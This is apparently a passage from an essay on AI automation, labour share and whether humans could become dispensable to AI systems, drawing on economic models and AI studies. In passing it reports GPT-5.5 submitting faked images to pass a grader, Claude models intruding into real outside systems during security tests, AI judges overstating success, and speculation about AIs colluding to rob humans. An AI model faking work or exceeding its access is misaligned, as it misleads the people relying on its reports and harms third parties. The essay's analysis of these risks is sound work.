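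Failed attempts cost money too. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and in the July test the best agent could spend up to $150 on each. A client who couldn't predict which projects would succeed might therefore have paid as much as $930 per usable result, more than the average freelancer's fee. At November's success rate and the same spending limit, that maximum would fall to about $360, not counting the time someone spends checking the work.

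In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models by the standards they apply to people, and the best two averaged 65%. In a follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. An employer who relied on such a model would still need someone to find and fix the faults in its work.

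Most people who want jobs still have them. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the trade publication HRD America. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it predates ChatGPT.

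### Higher wages, less weight

Unemployment is a poor guide to how much a group's work matters to everyone else. Economists often look instead at the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures showing that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, before the current wave of AI. It estimates that further automation would reduce the labour share again but raise average wages.

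A textbook formula shows how both can happen. Suppose each worker has capital k, and the labour share is s. If output per worker is k^(1−s), the average wage is

w = s × k^(1−s).

When k is 7.4, the wage rises from 1.28 to 1.36 as the labour share falls from 70% to 50%, because output grows faster than the workers' share of it shrinks. If the share falls to 10%, the wage drops to about 0.6. Workers' pay could therefore rise for years while other people's incomes depend on them less and less.

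In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models the end point of this process. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls work *bottleneck* work if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, such as producing energy and food. The rest is *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or live performance, which could stay at its present level without holding back the rest of the economy.

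Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, at least alongside people. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of it for humans, because if only people did one essential job, the rest of the economy would outgrow it until using machines there became worthwhile. In the long run,

output = A × (Q + H) + N,

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace people in jobs that machines also do, A is the output from each unit of computing power, and N is the value of any work left entirely to people. A person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

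Suppose that H is 100 units, A is 1 and N is zero.

| Computing power (Q) | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |

Nobody's pay falls in this table, but if computing power doubled every two years, the labour share would fall from 50% to 1% in about 13 years.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Even by the lower estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity, so that capacity would have to double about sixteen times to match them. The comparison is crude because a model may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

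The formula also shows that the owners of computing power would lose no income if everyone else stopped working, because their income, A × Q, doesn't depend on people's work. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare the question Restrepo answers to whether humans would bother to trade with ants. He answers that the trade would continue, but competition would give workers the full value of the computing power they saved, so the owners would gain nothing from it. This is the case in Jha's model where a group's presence adds nothing to its neighbours' income and patience can't keep the peace.

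### Would the transition be good for workers?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could move to a zone without AGI and keep producing as they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for something scarce, such as land, although he expects AGI to help produce more of what is scarce. The zone's residents would also need secure rights to their land, and a dispensable group may lack that legal protection.

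Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion* and question whether workers would gain. He starts his comparison from an economy with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI companies could gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive the value of what they produce.

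Thompson and his co-authors think full automation may take a long time. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary computer processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18. They cite a study that estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index have risen much faster than that estimate suggests, but the index covers only work that people can do on a computer.

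*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about the labour share. In its simulation, the share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new work for people, and at about 60% if new jobs balance the automated ones. Restrepo's result differs mainly because machines in his economy can do every kind of work, including any new kinds, so new jobs can't keep the labour share up.

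The order in which jobs lose their value could also affect people's ability to resist. Restrepo finds that if a lack of know-how delays automation, people whose work machines can't yet do may earn large temporary premiums, then take a sudden pay cut when machines can do their last remaining task. At any given time, the workers who could do the most damage by striking would be among the best paid, and they would have little reason to risk that pay for people whose pay had already fallen.

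### Work that people want from people

Human work might keep its value simply because it is human. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) tests this idea with a person whose satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

This person values the first unit of machine-made goods ten times as much as the first unit of human services. But each further unit of either is worth less than the last, and machines can produce far more while the supply of people hardly grows. If L stays at 1 and prices follow what an extra unit is worth to the buyer, human services take up a growing share of this person's spending.

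| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

The economist Alex Imas expects something like this. In *What will be scarce?*, he points out that Starbucks has hired more baristas after deciding it had automated too much. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is even higher for dining out, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, people valued human-made work 44% more when only one copy existed, but AI-generated work only 21% more. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but doesn't expect it to approach zero.

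Forethought's essay concludes that such tastes will probably slow the fall without stopping it. Seeing a play takes an evening, and people may stop going, even if tickets are free, once machines offer a much better way to spend the time. Human services also compete for spending with other scarce goods, such as land, and with goods like weapons, which each buyer wants more of than its rivals have. Companies also keep inventing substitutes. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, even though nobody else can make it.

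Demand for human performers depends on what human buyers want, and an AI with its own money might not care whether a singer is human. If humans received 20% of all income and spent half of it on one another's work, and AIs bought none, the labour share would be 10%. This work would not make AIs richer, so people could be fully employed and still be dispensable to AIs.

### How long would humans' other advantages last?

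Writers on automation often compare people to horses. The United States had 27.3 million horses in 1920, but only about 3 million horses and mules were left on its farms by 1960. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, objects that horses had basically one job, and that machines able to do human work would make humans obsolete only if several other things were also true. Unlike horses, people can also vote and own the companies that make the machines.

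Humans own nearly all the world's wealth, but unequally, and AI could widen the gap before any AI owns anything. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn a 10% annual return. One group saves 90% of this income and the other saves 10%. After thirty years, the first group has about 91% of the total. According to Forethought's essay, wealth is likely to end up with people who compete for status by investing, and the owners of computing power would need no one else's labour. Most people could therefore become dispensable to other humans before they become dispensable to AIs.

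Restrepo suggests two remedies. Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone a basic income, or they could treat computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, and share out the returns. Like Patel's basic income, both depend on a government continuing to pay. People could instead hold shares in their own names, but then they could sell them.

Humans are in the majority for now, but a company with enough chips can double the number of agents it runs in an afternoon. If there were one agent for every thousand people and the number doubled each year, agents would outnumber people within ten years. Legislators would have a strong reason not to give each agent a vote, since whoever owned the most computers could then win every election. Humans might therefore remain a majority of voters long after they had become a minority of the workforce, provided the police and army kept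 enforcing election results.

Voters and lawmakers might also keep their formal powers but leave the thinking to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or make value-laden decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But moderate and severe cases together seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these conversations higher than average. Private chats are only indirect evidence about politics, although Sharma and colleagues mention that some British MPs appear to use AI to help write speeches.

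Humans might still be able to inflict large losses on AIs that attacked them. Assadi observed in his conversation with Filan that weaker groups, such as insurgents, often do serious damage even in wars they lose. Filan added that richer AIs would have more for humans to destroy, though they might also be much better at guarding it. In Jha's model, only the prospect of such losses protects a dispensable group. Data centres are large, easy to find and dependent on power lines, which gives humans some leverage as long as people can still get near them.

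### Do AIs favour AIs?

Violence between groups requires people to see themselves as belonging to different groups, and some evidence already suggests that language models treat human and machine work differently. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between products, scientific papers and films, using one description written by a person and one by a model. The models picked the model-written description more often than thirteen human judges did, and the gap was widest for products.

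Later tests point the same way. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work on Epoch AI's tasks. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges for the Remote Labor Index, the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, according to the article in 新智元. Poor judgement could explain the overstatement as well as favouritism could. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakery only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape.

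The models in Laurito's experiments weren't told who had written each text, so they were favoring a style rather than other AIs. A human seller loses the customer in either case, but can avoid the bias by having a model rewrite the advertisement. A Tutsi in Rwanda couldn't hide his ethnic group so easily, because his identity card stated it. A preference for machine-written text therefore seems more likely to lose humans business than to make them targets for attack.

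There is less evidence about how AI agents behave when they trade or bargain with people. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025), GPT-4 played a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. GPT-4 cooperated until the other player cheated once, then never cooperated again. The prospect of permanently losing a trading partner can deter cheating, but it also means that one human mistake would end the relationship. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may be more willing to resume cooperation.

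Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had almost the opposite result. An earlier version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money because employees talked it into discounts and free goods. It had learned to please people and had no money of its own to protect. An agent that kept its profits might have bargained harder.

### Rights that AIs don't have

Assadi's argument depends on AIs owning property under the same law as humans, but the law is currently moving the other way. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by forbidding AI systems to own property, manage companies or marry. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that American copyright law requires a human author.

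The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a possible way around such rules. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that the company must follow a program's decisions, and then gives up their membership. The program would in effect control a company that can own property and sue. Other lawyers dispute whether this would work, and many states dissolve a company with no members.

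Assadi himself wouldn't give rights to today's models. He told Filan that rights don't make sense for an AI like Claude Opus 4.5, because an owner should have goals that stay fairly consistent across situations. An agent without lasting goals has little reason to worry about losing its property next year. For now, the law restrains the models only through AI companies and their customers, who can lose money in court.

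In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Those models had no property to lose by breaking the rules, so the incidents are weak evidence of how AIs with property would behave.

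Filan pointed out that if AIs had rights, people could no longer own them. Assadi answered that people could still own land, data, computing power and other companies. Computing power would matter most of these in Restrepo's economy, and ambitious AIs might well want to buy the chips they ran on.

### Where AIs differ from a human majority

People train AIs and can try to make them care about humans, whereas no persecuted minority has ever decided how the majority's children grew up. Filan noted that engineers can also record what a model learned from and examine its artificial neurons, and Assadi agreed that this is already better than what neuroscientists can do with a brain. Assadi thinks that paying AIs wages would give companies a stronger commercial reason to align them, presumably because an AI that shared its employer's aims would ask for lower wages.

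AIs also have no families to pass down stories of old wars and massacres. But language models learn from human writing, which includes centuries of abuse of minorities and a great deal of fiction in which people and machines fight. Nirenberg found that Europeans learned to hate Jews in places where hardly any Jews lived, so people can evidently acquire hatred from books and sermons alone. Developers can, however, train models against such hatred.

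Copying AI models could make humans either much safer or much less safe. The family in hiding from the earlier example survives if at least one of the twenty who know its address helps and none of them informs. Human neighbours may each decide differently, while copies of one model in the same situation will tend to decide alike.

| Chance that each one helps | Chance that each one informs | Family survives: 20 independent neighbours | Family survives: 20 identical copies |
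|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 88% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 32% | 10% |
| 95% | 1% | 82% | 95% |
| 95% | 5% | 36% | 95% |

When the AI agents are copies of one model, the family can't count on a lone rescuer among them, though it also needn't fear a lone informer. Its safety therefore depends almost entirely on how well the developer trained the model and on who controls the training afterwards. Rwanda's extremists had to threaten or replace mayors like Akayesu one by one, but someone who controls a widely used model could change every copy overnight.

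AIs may also be better than people at coordinating. In Weingast's model, a ruler gets away with robbing one group because the other group can't rely on joint resistance. AIs that could make reliable agreements would find it easier to defend humans together. But they would also find it easier to agree to rob only humans, because there would be less risk of one of them revealing the plan, a risk human conspirators have usually faced.

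AIs become obsolete, even though they don't grow old. Suppose a new model can do a job with one unit of computing power, which costs $2, while an older model needs ten units. The older model's work is worth $2 and costs $20, so nobody would hire it. It would be even less employable than a human, who doesn't need chips to live, and it would need savings to keep running. This supports Assadi's claim that AIs have reason to fear being next. Filan doubted that developers would want to build AIs that also looked forward to retirement, and Assadi replied that some people work harder because they look forward to it.

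Human majorities have always needed the same food, water and air as the minorities they lived among, so a town that poisoned its river to harm a minority would also have lost its own drinking water. AIs instead need electricity, cooling and raw materials, so a society of AIs could cover farmland with solar panels or let the air become unbreathable without hating anyone or suffering much harm itself.
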